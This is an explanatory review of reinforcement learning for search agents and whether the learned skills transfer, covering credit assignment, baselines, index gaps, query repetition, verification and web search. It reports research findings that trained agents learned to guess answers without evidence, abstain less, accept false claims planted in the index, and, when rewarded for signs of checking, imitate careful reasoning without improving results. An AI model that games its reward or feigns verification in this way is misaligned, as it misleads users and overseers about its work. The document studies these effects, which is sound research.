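# Whether reinforcement learning on search questions produces skills that transfer to other agent tasks

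## How search agents are trained and what transfer means

A search agent is a language model that answers a question by repeatedly calling a search tool and reading the results. Since early 2025, researchers have trained open models to do this by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each question several times and an algorithm then makes the high-reward attempts more probable. Most training questions are multi-hop, meaning that the answer requires combining facts from two or more documents, usually from Wikipedia. People want to use these agents for a much wider range of work, including research on the live web, written reports and office tasks in unfamiliar software. How well the training transfers to that work depends on what the reward strengthens, and estimates of transfer depend on what the trained model's score is compared with.

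In older systems that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the software fetches documents once, usually with the question itself as the query, and the model answers from them. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) traces the development from RAG to agents that decide when to search, what to search for and how to use the results. Some early agents followed hand-written prompts. Others were trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example outputs, in this case example searches. Reinforcement learning can train an agent without example searches, as long as there are questions with known answers.

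### One question, step by step

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes a sample attempt by its trained agent to find the birthplace of the singer behind a women's fragrance called Curious. The agent wrote a sentence of reasoning and then searched for the fragrance, which returned passages naming Britney Spears. It searched for her birthplace and found McComb, Mississippi. It then ran a third search, on the location of McComb, before giving the answer it already had. A model with similar training but no search tool identified the singer as Beyoncé and answered Houston.

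The second query needs Spears's name, which appears in the first passage but not in the question. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues, 2026) gives this dependence on earlier results as the reason a single round of retrieval falls short on multi-hop questions.

The model only produces text, and a surrounding program, the harness, turns that text into action. Search-R1 prompts the model to put its reasoning, queries and final answer between different pairs of tags. When a closing search tag appears, the harness stops the model, extracts the query and sends it to the retriever, the system that picks which documents to return. The harness then inserts the passages into the text between another pair of tags, and the model continues writing. The loop ends when the model writes an answer between answer tags or reaches the limit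 of four actions. If a turn contains neither a query nor an answer, the harness adds a line saying that the action was wrong and the model should rethink. A rollout is one complete run of this loop, including all the reasoning, queries and results.

### The open recipe

The standard method starts from a small model with public weights. Jin and colleagues used Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, each in two versions: a base model, trained only to continue text, and an instruct model, further trained to follow instructions. They did not train either version on demonstrations of searching before reinforcement learning.

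Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) built *HotpotQA*, a set of 113,000 questions about Wikipedia that each require several supporting documents. Its questions take two hops. *Locate Then Ask* (2022) describes 2WikiMultiHopQA as having questions of two to four hops. MuSiQue questions also take two to four hops and tend to produce the lowest scores. Researchers use Bamboogle, a hand-written set of 125 two-hop questions, for testing. Search-R1 trains on a mix of HotpotQA and Natural Questions, a single-hop set, and its tests add two more single-hop sets, TriviaQA and PopQA.

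The search tool is a fixed copy of Wikipedia from 2018. A retriever named E5 converts the query and every passage into vectors and returns the three passages closest to the query. A fixed copy is cheap to run and gives the same results for the same query every time, but its missing information also affects what the agent learns. The format of the search call varies between agents. Search-R1 uses its own tags, while other agents write a JSON object that names the tool and its arguments. Jayadas and colleagues used the tool-call format that their model, Qwen3.5, had already been trained on.

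Once a rollout is complete, the algorithm adjusts the model's weights token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). Much of the rollout, however, is Wikipedia text that the model did not write. The recipe therefore masks the retrieved text: those tokens stay in the context, where the model can read them, but contribute nothing to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. Without the mask, a successful rollout would also train the model to recite whatever passages happened to be in it. Jin and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter base model both ways. Its average exact match over seven question sets was 0.431 with the mask and 0.343 without it. (Exact match, or EM, counts an answer as right only if it equals a reference answer after normalization.)

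The last component of training is an outcome reward, which in Search-R1 is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Well-chosen queries and careful checks earn no reward by themselves. Training this way is inexpensive by the field's standards. Jayadas and colleagues trained a model with 0.8 billion parameters on four rented GPUs for roughly $120 to $140 per pass through the data.

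### How one reward reaches every token

An algorithm has to turn that single number into changes to thousands of tokens. Search-R1 mostly used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect at each point. Many other search agents use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and which drops the second network. For each question the model produces a group of rollouts, and each rollout gets an advantage:

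A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four rollouts earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.75 / 4), or about 0.433. Each rollout's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. The successful rollout therefore gets 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) calculates the standard deviation this way, dividing by the number of rollouts. Software that divides by one less gives advantages of +1.5 and −0.5, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.

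With 0/1 rewards the result depends only on q, the fraction of rollouts that succeed. A success gets √((1−q)/q) and a failure gets −√(q/(1−q)). Rare successes therefore count for more, and one success among sixteen rollouts would get +3.87. If all the rollouts succeed or all of them fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. Jayadas and colleagues suspect that this is why their small model scored lower when trained on exact match alone (0.271 on average) than with two rewards that gave partial credit for overlapping words (0.305 and 0.307). They did not record how much rewards varied within groups, so the explanation remains a guess.

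The algorithm then raises the following quantity, averaged over the tokens that the model wrote:

min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A)

Here ρ is the token's new probability divided by its old one. The update makes the token more probable in that context when A is positive and less probable when A is negative. Clipping, usually with ε at 0.2, removes the incentive to change the probability a lot in one update, and a small separate penalty discourages drift from the starting model.

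The advantage A is the same for every token in a rollout, as *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) notes. Suppose the Curious rollout was the one success among four. The decision to identify the singer first and the sensible query about Spears's birthplace each get +1.73, but so do the opening and closing search tags, the stock phrases in the reasoning and the unnecessary third search.

The advantages in a group add up to zero, so a habit that all four rollouts share gets one push up of 1.73 and three pushes down of 0.58, which roughly cancel. Training therefore strengthens whatever sets the successful rollouts apart from the failed ones. Early in training, this includes correct tags, because a rollout with a malformed tag receives no documents to check and usually fails, while one with correct tags sometimes succeeds. Good searching and correct tags therefore occur in the same rollouts, and the outcome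 reward does not separate them. The trained model may have learned a general habit of looking up missing facts, a narrow habit of writing a certain tag after a certain prompt, or, most likely, some of both. Training scores don't reveal the proportions, because both habits produce the same score on the training tasks.

Some evidence suggests that narrow skills, such as following a format, can account for much of the improvement. In a follow-up study, *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) added a small reward for using the tags correctly. Under PPO, this raised the 3-billion-parameter base model's average score from 0.303 to 0.389 and its Bamboogle score from 0.088 to 0.323. The average rose only from 0.325 to 0.334 for the instruct model of the same size, which was already better at following a format, and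 from 0.431 to 0.434 for the 7-billion-parameter base model. Difficulty with the format had therefore held back the weakest model.

PPO's token-by-token estimates do not remove the problem, because the only real reward still comes at the end. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a PPO run in which the model produced more and more thinking tags until training collapsed. In the ten steps before the collapse, the number of tags correlated with reward at 0.43, against −0.05 in a stable run. Xu and colleagues think the tags received credit merely for occurring alongside reward. A correlation over only ten steps does not prove this, but the explanation fits how PPO assigns credit.

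### Three versions from March 2025

Search-R1 appeared in the same month as two similar systems, described in *R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) and *ReSearch* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025). A comparison in *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) shows that all three skip the supervised imitation stage that some later agents begin with. They differ mainly in their training questions and in how they reward correct formatting.

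| | Search-R1 | R1-Searcher | ReSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training questions | Natural Questions and HotpotQA | HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA (8,148 in the main stage) | MuSiQue only (19,938) |
| Documents | Wikipedia, 2018 | Wikipedia, 2019 | Wikipedia, 2018 |
| Retriever | E5, top 3 passages | BGE | E5, top 5 passages |
| Answer reward | Exact match | Word overlap (F1) | Word overlap (F1) |
| Reward for format | None | 0.5 in the first stage; −2 for errors in the second | 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format |
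| Main algorithm | PPO | Reinforce++ | GRPO |

R1-Searcher rewards format most explicitly. Its first stage uses just 350 questions and gives a reward of 0.5 for searching at least once and 0.5 for correct markup, but none for a right answer. When Song and colleagues left that stage out, their Llama model stopped searching and answered from memory.

All three groups tested their agents on question sets not used in training. ReSearch is the clearest case because it was trained only on MuSiQue. Its 7-billion-parameter instruct version reached 43.5% exact match on HotpotQA and 47.6% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where the best prompted method in the comparison reached 34.4% and 27.9%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the skill does not depend on particular facts or question patterns. That seems fair for these tests, but they used the same Wikipedia index, retriever, tags and short answers as training.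 Song and colleagues also tried replacing the index with Google search, and concluded that their model had learned to retrieve instead of memorizing a response format. But their test kept the same query markup, so a model that depended on that markup could also have passed.

### Four kinds of change

A stricter test changes something the agent may have come to depend on. The mildest change is to the retriever. The agent asks the same kind of question through the same tool, but the tool returns different documents because it searches a different collection, ranks results differently, or runs a live web search through a commercial engine. Queries that worked well with E5 may work badly with an engine that matches keywords, and web pages are longer and messier than Wikipedia passages.

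The kind of task can change while the search tool stays the same. A two-hop question needs two or three searches and has a name or a date as its answer. A long browsing task may need dozens of searches, and a research report has no single reference answer to match. Stopping at the first plausible answer works well on two-hop questions but is a poor habit for long browsing tasks and research reports.

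A change of tool interface alters only the tool's name, description or call format, while the search engine and the questions stay the same. This matters most for separating search skill from familiarity with a format. An agent can write an excellent query and still get no results if it uses its old tags and the new harness requires JSON.

Finally, the whole environment can change. The agent may have to work in a shop's database, a command line or a spreadsheet, where search is one tool among many or is absent. The tags and query style it learned are then of little use. Any benefit from the training has to come from broader habits, such as noticing that a fact is missing, finding it and trying again after a failure.

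Real tests often change several things at once. Moving an agent to the web can change the retriever, the length of the documents and the tool's call format, so a drop in the score does not show which change caused it.

### Transfer as a difference between two scores

Transfer is the change in score on a held-out task, one not used in training, relative to the same model before the training in question:

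transfer = score of the trained model − score of the untrained model

Both scores have to come from the same harness, with the same prompt, tools, limits and grading. Only the weights may differ.

Comparing scores from different harnesses can misstate transfer. Suppose a team trains a model on HotpotQA and tests it on hotel-booking tasks, where it scores 46%. The company that released the untrained model had published a score of 30% on the same tasks, so the team announces a transfer of 16 points. But the team's harness retries failed tool calls and summarizes long histories, and the company's did neither. The untrained model scores 44% in the team's harness, so the transfer is 2 points and the other 14 came from the software. If the untrained model had scored 49% there, the training would have done harm, but the team would still have announced a gain of 16. If the team had also trained on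 a few thousand booking tasks, the gain might be large and real, but it would be weak evidence of what search questions teach.

Xu and colleagues reran Search-R1 on a 7-billion-parameter model and got an average score of 0.403. They then trained again, changing only the prompt template to one that did not ask for written reasoning, and got 0.422. The new template gained 1.9 points over their own rerun, but it would have looked like a loss of 0.9 points if they had compared it with the 0.431 that Jin and colleagues had published.

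Comparing a trained agent with a different method can also understate the gain from training. The main results for Search-R1 include no score for the untrained model in the same prompt and loop. Jin and colleagues compare the trained agent with other methods, of which plain RAG is the strongest at 7 billion parameters, and their headline improvement of 41% is relative to RAG. That figure combines the effect of the training with the effect of the loop. For the 3-billion-parameter instruct model, RAG scored 0.270 and the GRPO-trained agent 0.336, a gap of under 7 points. Jayadas and colleagues later ran this model on their own pipeline and measured 0.199 before training and 0.341 after. That is a gain of about 14 points, twice what the comparison with RAG suggests, because the untrained model did worse in the loop than with plain RAG.

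Even a proper baseline needs interpretation, because an untrained model can score badly for reasons that have little to do with searching. The 0.8-billion-parameter model of Jayadas and colleagues raised its seven-set average from 0.092 to 0.352 in its best run. At the start of training, 72 to 75% of its rollouts produced no valid answer, mostly because they hit the 8,192-token limit. By the end of that run, that share had fallen to 1%. Part of the gain therefore came from learning to finish within this harness's limits. The prompt also affected the baseline. Before any training, a shorter prompt raised exact match 6.6-fold, and picking the best of twelve variants raised it roughly another 1.7-fold. If those factors hold for the seven-set average, the untrained model would have scored about 0.008 with the original prompt, and the same trained model would have shown a gain of more than 40-fold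 instead of 3.8-fold.

A transfer effect of 2 or 3 points, measured from one training run on one small benchmark, is hard to distinguish from zero. In these experiments, changing only the random seed moved the average score by 3 to 5 points, with the same reward and comparable amounts of training. Small benchmarks add further uncertainty. Bamboogle has 125 questions, so a score of 40% has a standard error of more than 4 points.

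## What training changes in how the agent queries, checks and repeats

An agent can only carry over to other tasks the habits it learned in training. Its score may rise because it writes better queries or just because it guesses more readily, so a higher score is not enough to identify those habits. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) points out that few studies have tested the usual assumption that rewarding final answers also teaches effective searching.

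The most detailed test is in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* by Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026). They trained agents with the same code on the same 9,000 questions from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA, varying one factor at a time. By default, they used Qwen3-8B and allowed at most four search turns per question. They measured accuracy on 4,125 questions from five datasets.

### Four ways to assign credit

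Zhao and colleagues compared the plain outcome reward, which they call Search-R1 after the agent that popularized it, with three methods that also give credit to individual steps. All four used GRPO.

GiGPO finds points where different rollouts on the same question reached a similar state, and compares what each did next. If two rollouts had both just found Britney Spears's name, and one then searched for her birthplace and the other for her albums, GiGPO would compare those two queries. Tree-GRPO creates such comparisons by returning to a step in an existing rollout and running new continuations from it.

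IGPO rewards each search by how much it raises the model's own probability of the correct answer:

reward for turn t = log p(correct answer after turn t) − log p(correct answer before turn t)

A search that raises this probability from 0.1 to 0.4 earns log 4, or about 1.39. One that leaves it unchanged earns nothing.

The step-level methods did not reliably improve accuracy. On Qwen3-8B, the average exact match was 49.5 for Search-R1, which uses a plain outcome reward, compared with 49.1 for IGPO, 47.2 for GiGPO and 44.6 for Tree-GRPO. The outcome reward scored highest in three of the five combinations of model and call format that Zhao and colleagues tried. IGPO was the least dependable. With the Qwen2.5-7B base model it scored only 29.7, and the agent searched exactly once per question. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a weaker model's probabilities are too noisy to serve as a reward.

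### Whether trained agents write better queries

Zhao and colleagues ran the trained Qwen3-8B agents on 2,000 new questions with labeled supporting documents. At every search, they gave the untrained model the same question and search history, asked it to write the next query, and compared what the two queries retrieved. They measured recall, the percentage of the supporting documents that a query finds, and overlap, the percentage of its results that earlier searches had already returned.

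| Reward method | Recall, trained | Recall, untrained | Overlap, trained | Overlap, untrained | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 37.23 | 41.73 | 4.20 | 7.87 | 2.00 |
| GiGPO | 49.58 | 40.00 | 10.48 | 7.64 | 1.67 |
| IGPO | 43.09 | 43.62 | 40.15 | 36.02 | 3.00 |
| Tree-GRPO | 39.76 | 42.55 | 26.51 | 8.66 | 2.05 |

The trained and untrained figures can be compared only within a row, because each trained agent produced its own search histories. Only GiGPO clearly improved recall, by almost 10 points. IGPO left it about the same, and the other two methods lowered it. Search-R1 did learn to look in new places, since its overlap fell by almost half.

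Lower recall per query does not always mean worse searching. A focused query that finds one of two supporting documents has a recall of 50%, and a second query can find the other. The test also leaves out other skills that training may improve, such as reading the passages correctly and knowing when to stop. Still, the test gives little support to the idea that reinforcement learning on search questions generally makes an agent better at writing queries.

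Zhao and colleagues attribute each pattern to how the method assigns credit. GiGPO discounts rewards by their distance from the end of the rollout, so a step gets more reward when the answer follows soon after. This favors short rollouts with productive queries. IGPO can reward a search even when the final answer is wrong, which encourages the agent to keep searching. Tree-GRPO has neither incentive and falls in between on most measures. Search-R1 has no step-level preference, so its strategy comes only from what happened to produce right answers.

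The explanation for GiGPO fits the study's other experiments well, since its agents averaged fewer than 1.8 searches in all but one setting. The explanation for IGPO is less certain, because its agent made 3.0 searches per question in the main experiment but only about 1.5 when Zhao and colleagues doubled the batch size and kept the same reward. IGPO's high overlap is also partly a result of searching so many times. Given the same histories, the untrained model had an overlap of 36%, presumably because little was left to find by the third search. Tree-GRPO's agent is a clearer case of learned repetition, since its overlap was three times the untrained model's after about two searches.

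### Rewards for answers without evidence

Some of the training signal was unrelated to finding evidence, because the usual 2018 copy of Wikipedia lacks many of the documents that the question writers used. Zhao and colleagues counted 295,331 missing supporting documents across the three datasets. Of their 9,000 training questions, 3,321 lacked evidence in the index.

Under GRPO, an agent learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all earn the same reward, so these questions can do harm only when some rollouts succeed and others fail. The Search-R1 agent answered 1,697 of them correctly at least once, including 831 that it got right in every rollout. On the other 866, almost 10% of the training set, results were mixed, and training reinforced whatever the successful rollouts had done, including any searches that found nothing useful. The other three methods had between 698 and 890 questions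 with mixed results.

The model probably guessed from memory. Some answers may instead have appeared in passages that the datasets do not label as evidence, and Zhao and colleagues did not check how often this happened. The reward is the same either way. *Search-G1* (2026) describes this weakness more generally: an outcome reward treats correct answers alike, whether or not the agent needed the search or used its results.

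Zhao and colleagues added the missing documents and retrained all four agents. The table gives average exact match for each combination of training and test index.

| Reward method | Trained on old, tested on corrected | Trained and tested on corrected | Trained and tested on old | Trained on corrected, tested on old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.69 | 49.49 | 36.15 | 39.89 |
| GiGPO | 44.11 | 47.23 | 36.86 | 37.76 |
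| IGPO | 43.70 | 49.12 | 36.44 | 40.54 |
| Tree-GRPO | 42.57 | 44.63 | 35.76 | 35.60 |

Training on the corrected index added 2 to 6 points when the test also used that index. Search-R1 and IGPO still gained about 4 points when tested on the old index, so the benefit did not depend on having the extra documents at test time. When trained and tested on the old index, all four methods scored within about a point of one another, so using only that index would hide most differences between them. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the index matters more than the training algorithm. This holds among the three best methods, but Tree-GRPO trails Search-R1 by almost 5 points on the corrected index, which is as large as most of the index effects.

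They also removed the 3,321 questions and trained on the rest. The choice of training index then made a difference of only 0.2 to 1.0 points, so the missing documents seem to be the cause. The paper's two tables for this experiment give opposite index labels for every method except Tree-GRPO, so the direction of the other three differences is unclear. Under Search-R1's reward, the smaller training set gave a score of about 46, roughly 2 points better than training with the unanswerable questions included and 3.5 points worse than training with their documents restored. The old index therefore seems to have lowered the score both by leading training to reward guesses and by wasting a third of the questions. The sizes of these two effects are approximate, since Jayadas and colleagues saw differences this large from the random seed alone.

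### Call format and other training settings

The format of the search call also affected what the agents learned. Zhao and colleagues compared Search-R1's tags with the Hermes format, a JSON object that Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had learned to write before this training. Hermes scored higher in six of eight comparisons. With the plain outcome reward, Qwen3-8B scored 49.5 with Hermes and 42.4 with tags, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 45.2 and 39.6 respectively. The Qwen2.5 base model could not write JSON reliably, so its training failed completely with Hermes, but it scored 45.5 with the simpler tags.

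Part of this effect may come from other settings. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the batch size for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with tags, its score rose from 39.6 to 44.9, almost matching Hermes at the original batch size. These experiments also used the same format for training and testing, so they show which format is easier to learn with but not whether a trained agent can switch formats.

The Search-R1 score for Qwen3-8B fell from 49.5 to 43.1 as the batch grew from 32 to 512 questions. In a large batch, later updates use rollouts generated before the earlier updates changed the model. More varied questions mostly helped stability. With the total amount of training fixed, 9,000, 15,000 and 45,000 different questions gave similar best scores, but at least one method collapsed late in training with each of the two smaller sets. Scores usually peaked in the first half of training, so the final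 version of an agent may be worse than an earlier one.

### How long the agent searches

An agent that has learned to search until it has enough evidence should benefit from a higher search limit on hard questions. Zhao and colleagues trained agents with limits of 4, 8, 16 and 32 turns and tested each agent at all four limits. They report that allowing more searches at test time than in training never added more than 0.3 points, although their detailed results include one larger gain of 0.5 points, for the Search-R1 agent trained with a limit of 8.

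The agents hardly searched more when they were allowed more turns. The Search-R1 agent trained with a limit of 4 averaged 1.72 searches at that limit and 1.73 at a limit of 32. The IGPO agent averaged 3.00 searches at every limit, so it seems to have followed a fixed routine rather than judged the evidence. Lowering the limit could reduce scores sharply. The Search-R1 agent trained with 8 turns scored 44.3 at that limit but only 21.0 with 4, probably because many of its rollouts ended before it answered.

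Training with a higher turn limit did not solve the problem. When the limit for both training and testing rose from 4 turns to 32, exact match fell from 49.5 to 43.3 for Search-R1, from 47.2 to 42.3 for GiGPO and from 49.1 to 44.9 for IGPO. Tree-GRPO stayed near 44. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop to unstable training on long rollouts. They also note that eight searches are enough for almost all of these questions, so the experiment provides little evidence about budgets for long browsing tasks.

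In other experiments, training raised the number of searches in some cases and lowered it in others. *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* (2026) tests Qwen2.5 instruct models on 51,713 questions before and after training, with a limit of four actions including the answer, which allows at most three searches. The 3-billion-parameter model went from 2.28 searches per question to 3.00, and the 7-billion-parameter model from 1.64 to 3.00. Every training method it compares ended at exactly that maximum. In the longest runs by Jayadas and colleagues, however, a reward with partial credit cut searches from 6.6 to 3.4 per question, while an exact-match reward left them at 6.2. They suspect that the token limit acts as a hidden penalty on length, because a rollout that runs out of tokens earns nothing. Under exact match, a finished but wrong answer also earns nothing,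 so the agent has less incentive to finish. *KARL* (2026) also reports that after training, rollouts were shorter and the agent solved more questions.

In *MTA-Agent*, Peng, Qin and colleagues (2026) report the clearest rise in search depth. They trained Qwen3-VL models, which read images as well as text, on about 21,000 questions that start from a picture. One question shows a photo of a Ferrari and asks which city has a monument to the pilot whose emblem the carmaker adopted. The agent had up to six turns and could search the web, run reverse image searches, read pages and extract text from images.

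Before training, the agent averaged 2.27 turns, and 62% of its attempts ended within two. After training, it averaged 4.28, and 32% of attempts reached the six-turn limit. The paper's conclusion instead gives a rise from 1.76 to 3.62, where 1.76 matches the untrained 32-billion-parameter model's average turn count on a single benchmark. The share of attempts using web search rose from 72% to 99%, and the share using reverse image search rose from 55% to 79%. The 32-billion-parameter model's average score over six benchmarks rose from 40.9% to 54.6%.

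Peng and colleagues' choice of questions may explain why their results differ from Zhao and colleagues'. They discarded multi-hop questions that a search engine could answer directly, so stopping after one search would rarely have earned a reward. But the two studies also used different models, tools and document sources, and Peng and colleagues did not report how many turns an agent takes after training on easier questions. Their agent took more turns after training, but the share of attempts in which it opened a full page fell to 24%.

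### Repeated queries

Extra searches help only if they find something new. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compares long-running agents and identifies repeated queries as the clearest behavioral predictor of failure. The least accurate agent also searched the most. These are correlations, and an agent may repeat queries because a question is hard, but repetition is still worth tracking.

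Training can make agents repeat queries much more often. In *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models*, the rate of duplicate queries for the 3-billion-parameter model rose from 23.9% to 42.4% under GRPO and to 54.1% under RLOO, a similar algorithm. Making three searches instead of two gives more chances to repeat, but that cannot fully explain the rise, because a variant that gave no positive credit to searches without new documents kept the rate at 24.8% with the same number of searches. The larger model stayed below 8.5% under every method. *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related problem in two other agents, AutoRefine and ReSeek, which issued fewer distinct queries as training went on and found little additional evidence.

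Two agents built for longer tasks repeated themselves less with training. *LiteResearcher* (2026) describes a model that, after supervised fine-tuning, often failed because it kept sending the same query or reopening the same page. Reinforcement learning largely removed these loops. *ModalSearcher* (2026) counts a repeat when two queries are nearly identical in meaning and share at least three of their five results. By that measure, repeats declined during 110 training steps.

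The contrast may depend on how much harm repetition does. Loops in both longer-task agents could use up the whole budget before the agent answered, so the outcome reward penalized them. An agent allowed three searches can waste one and still answer correctly. No one has tested this explanation directly, but it suggests that an outcome reward discourages repetition only where repetition causes failure.

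### Checking before answering

Verification, or checking a candidate answer before committing to it, is probably the most useful habit an agent could take to a new task, but there is very little evidence about it. *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-training to Obtain Them* (Jin, Paladugu and Xiong, 2025) provides the only direct count before and after training, for a single model with 1.7 billion parameters. A language model read each rollout and marked whether the reasoning showed certain behaviors at any point, including verification, which the paper defines as validating results across several sources and citing evidence.

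After training with an outcome reward, the agent verified in 25.2% of rollouts, down from 28.3%. The share in which it weighed the authority of sources fell from 18.1% to 9.8%, and the share in which it recovered from errors fell from 39.7% to 11.2%. Its average score on three benchmarks rose from 7.7 to 13.9. The drop in verification is small enough to be noise. The drop in error recovery is too large for that, although an agent that makes fewer mistakes also has fewer to correct. The method also counts what the agent wrote about checking, and those checks may not have affected its answer.

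*EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) tested this behavior directly by planting several rewordings of a false claim in the Wikipedia index while leaving the true source in place. With eight rewordings present, Search-R1 switched to the false answer on 66% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, compared with 61% for its starting model. The two used different prompts, and only the starting model's prompt allowed it to decline to answer. But the gap was wider, at 68% against 59%, when Yang, Zeng and Li trained the same model themselves with a prompt that allowed this.

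Training made the agent better at finding the true source, but more likely to accept a false claim when it did not find that source. On questions that each agent could answer from the clean index, training raised the share of rollouts that found the true source from 20% to 31% with eight false copies present. When they found the source, the trained and untrained agents accepted the false claim about equally often (34% and 31% of the time). When they did not, the trained agent accepted the claim 82% of the time and the untrained agent 70%.

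After training, the agent was also much less willing to say that it did not know. Yang, Zeng and Li deleted the evidence for some questions and told the agents that they could abstain. The untrained model abstained 47% of the time. After 100 training steps with an exact-match reward, it abstained between 3% and 14% of the time across three runs. Exact match gives zero for both abstentions and wrong answers, so there is no penalty for guessing. However, much of the drop was in a general willingness to abstain, whether or not the evidence was there. Every model they tested abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was present.

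According to *DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark called SeekBench found that search agents trained by reinforcement learning answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of rollouts. This result lacks a comparison with the untrained model, so training could have created the habit or failed to remove it.

Rewarding signs of checking can increase checking without improving results. When Jin, Paladugu and Xiong added 0.1 to the reward for each desirable behavior in a rollout, verification rose to 67.3%, but the agent performed worse overall than with the plain outcome reward. They think it learned to imitate the look of careful reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning worked better. When the fine-tuning examples contained all four target behaviors, the same reinforcement learning reached an average of 22.3 instead of 13.9. Examples that ended in wrong answers worked about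 as well as those with right answers.

Yang, Zeng and Li also needed to give their agent examples. When they trained it with a reward that penalized wrong answers, it accepted the false claim 69% of the time with eight copies present. Adding demonstrations of searching past the false copies and a bonus for finding the source reduced this to 29%. Their training used the same kind of planted claims as the test, so part of that gain comes from practice with the test's format. Both results fit the way GRPO works, since it can strengthen a check only if some of the model's rollouts already contain one.

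## From a fixed document collection to live web search

Most of the agents described so far learned to search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia with E5. The mildest test of whether that skill transfers is to give them a different search engine.

### What a different search engine changes

BM25, an older method that ranks passages by the query's exact words, may miss a relevant passage that E5 would find by comparing meanings. E5 returns whole passages, while Google returns a title, an address and a short snippet for each page. The answer may be on the page but not in the snippet, and an agent trained without a tool for opening pages has not learned to check the full page.

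The web also contains different documents. *DeepResearcher* (Zheng, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes sites that block automated visitors and return irrelevant text or nothing at all. Web pages can also contradict each other, which may be a particular problem for trained agents. In the planted-claim experiment by Yang, Zeng and Li, training made an agent more likely to accept a false claim when it had not found the true source. But the web has many documents that the 2018 Wikipedia copy lacks, so an agent's score can rise on the web even if its habits transfer badly.

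Changing the retriever alone can change an agent's score by several points. In *ITER*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced only the retriever of a 30-billion-parameter deep-research agent, using one that also reads the original question, the agent's latest reasoning and its earlier queries. The agent's success rate rose from 72.0% to 78.7% on one benchmark and from 43.7% to 49.2% on another. They also analyzed 26,482 rollouts in which each search returned ten documents. An average of 6.6 were new on the third search, and 3.9 from the eighth search onward. The gain from another search therefore depends partly on how the retriever ranks documents.

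*SimpleWikiSearch* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) notes that scores also depend on the Wikipedia snapshot, how the text is split into chunks and the format of the results, and that papers often leave these settings unspecified.

### Three agents and four search engines

In their follow-up study to Search-R1, Jin and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter base model three times on the 2018 Wikipedia copy. One agent searched with BM25, one with exact E5, and one with a faster, approximate version of E5 that sometimes misses the closest passages. They then tested every agent with all three engines and with Google. The 512 test questions were the 125 from Bamboogle, the 198 graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond, and 189 short factual questions from SimpleQA. The paper reports the three sets separately. Combining them gives these percentages of correct answers:

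| Engine in training | Tested with BM25 | Tested with approximate E5 | Tested with exact E5 | Tested with Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 26.4 | 27.7 | 32.4 | 44.1 |
| Approximate E5 | 27.3 | 27.1 | 30.7 | 48.0 |
| Exact E5 | 28.9 | 28.5 | 31.3 | 47.3 |

The engine used in the test mattered far more than the engine used in training. Switching from BM25 to Google raised every agent's score by 18 to 21 points, while the choice of training engine changed scores by at most 4. Training with an engine also gave agents no consistent advantage when they were tested on it. The BM25 agent scored lowest of the three on BM25, and the approximate-E5 agent scored lowest on approximate E5. Most of these differences between agents are within the noise, since each score has a standard error of about 2 points.

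This is somewhat surprising, because the engine clearly affected behavior during training. With BM25, the agent searched more and more, apparently to make up for poor results. With E5, it searched more moderately. In another run, the engine returned random passages, and the agent soon stopped searching. However, the BM25 agent scored 3 to 4 points below the other two on Google, so its search habits may have lowered its score.

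Jin and colleagues conclude that their agents generalize well across search engines. The results support this in that no agent's performance collapsed on an unfamiliar engine. But the grid omits the untrained model, which might also have gained 20 points from Google. The gains were also concentrated in questions that Google answers well. For the exact-E5 agent, moving from BM25 to Google raised the SimpleQA score from 24.9% to 60.3%, while the GPQA score fell from 31.3% to 29.3%.

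The earlier Google test by Song and colleagues has the same gap. Their agent did 18.2% better on Bamboogle with Google than with its local index, but they did not report the same comparison for the untrained model. GPT-4o-mini also summarized each web page before the agent saw it, so the agent did not have to process long, messy pages.

### Harder questions on Google

*SAGE* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested Wikipedia-trained agents on questions that need the web, though its main aim was to generate better training questions. A language model starts from a random Wikipedia page, searches for related facts and writes a question that should take a set number of searches. A second agent then tries to answer it. If the question is too easy or the answer seems wrong, the first model sees the attempts and revises the question. The resulting questions take 4.9 searches on average, compared with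 2.7 for MuSiQue.

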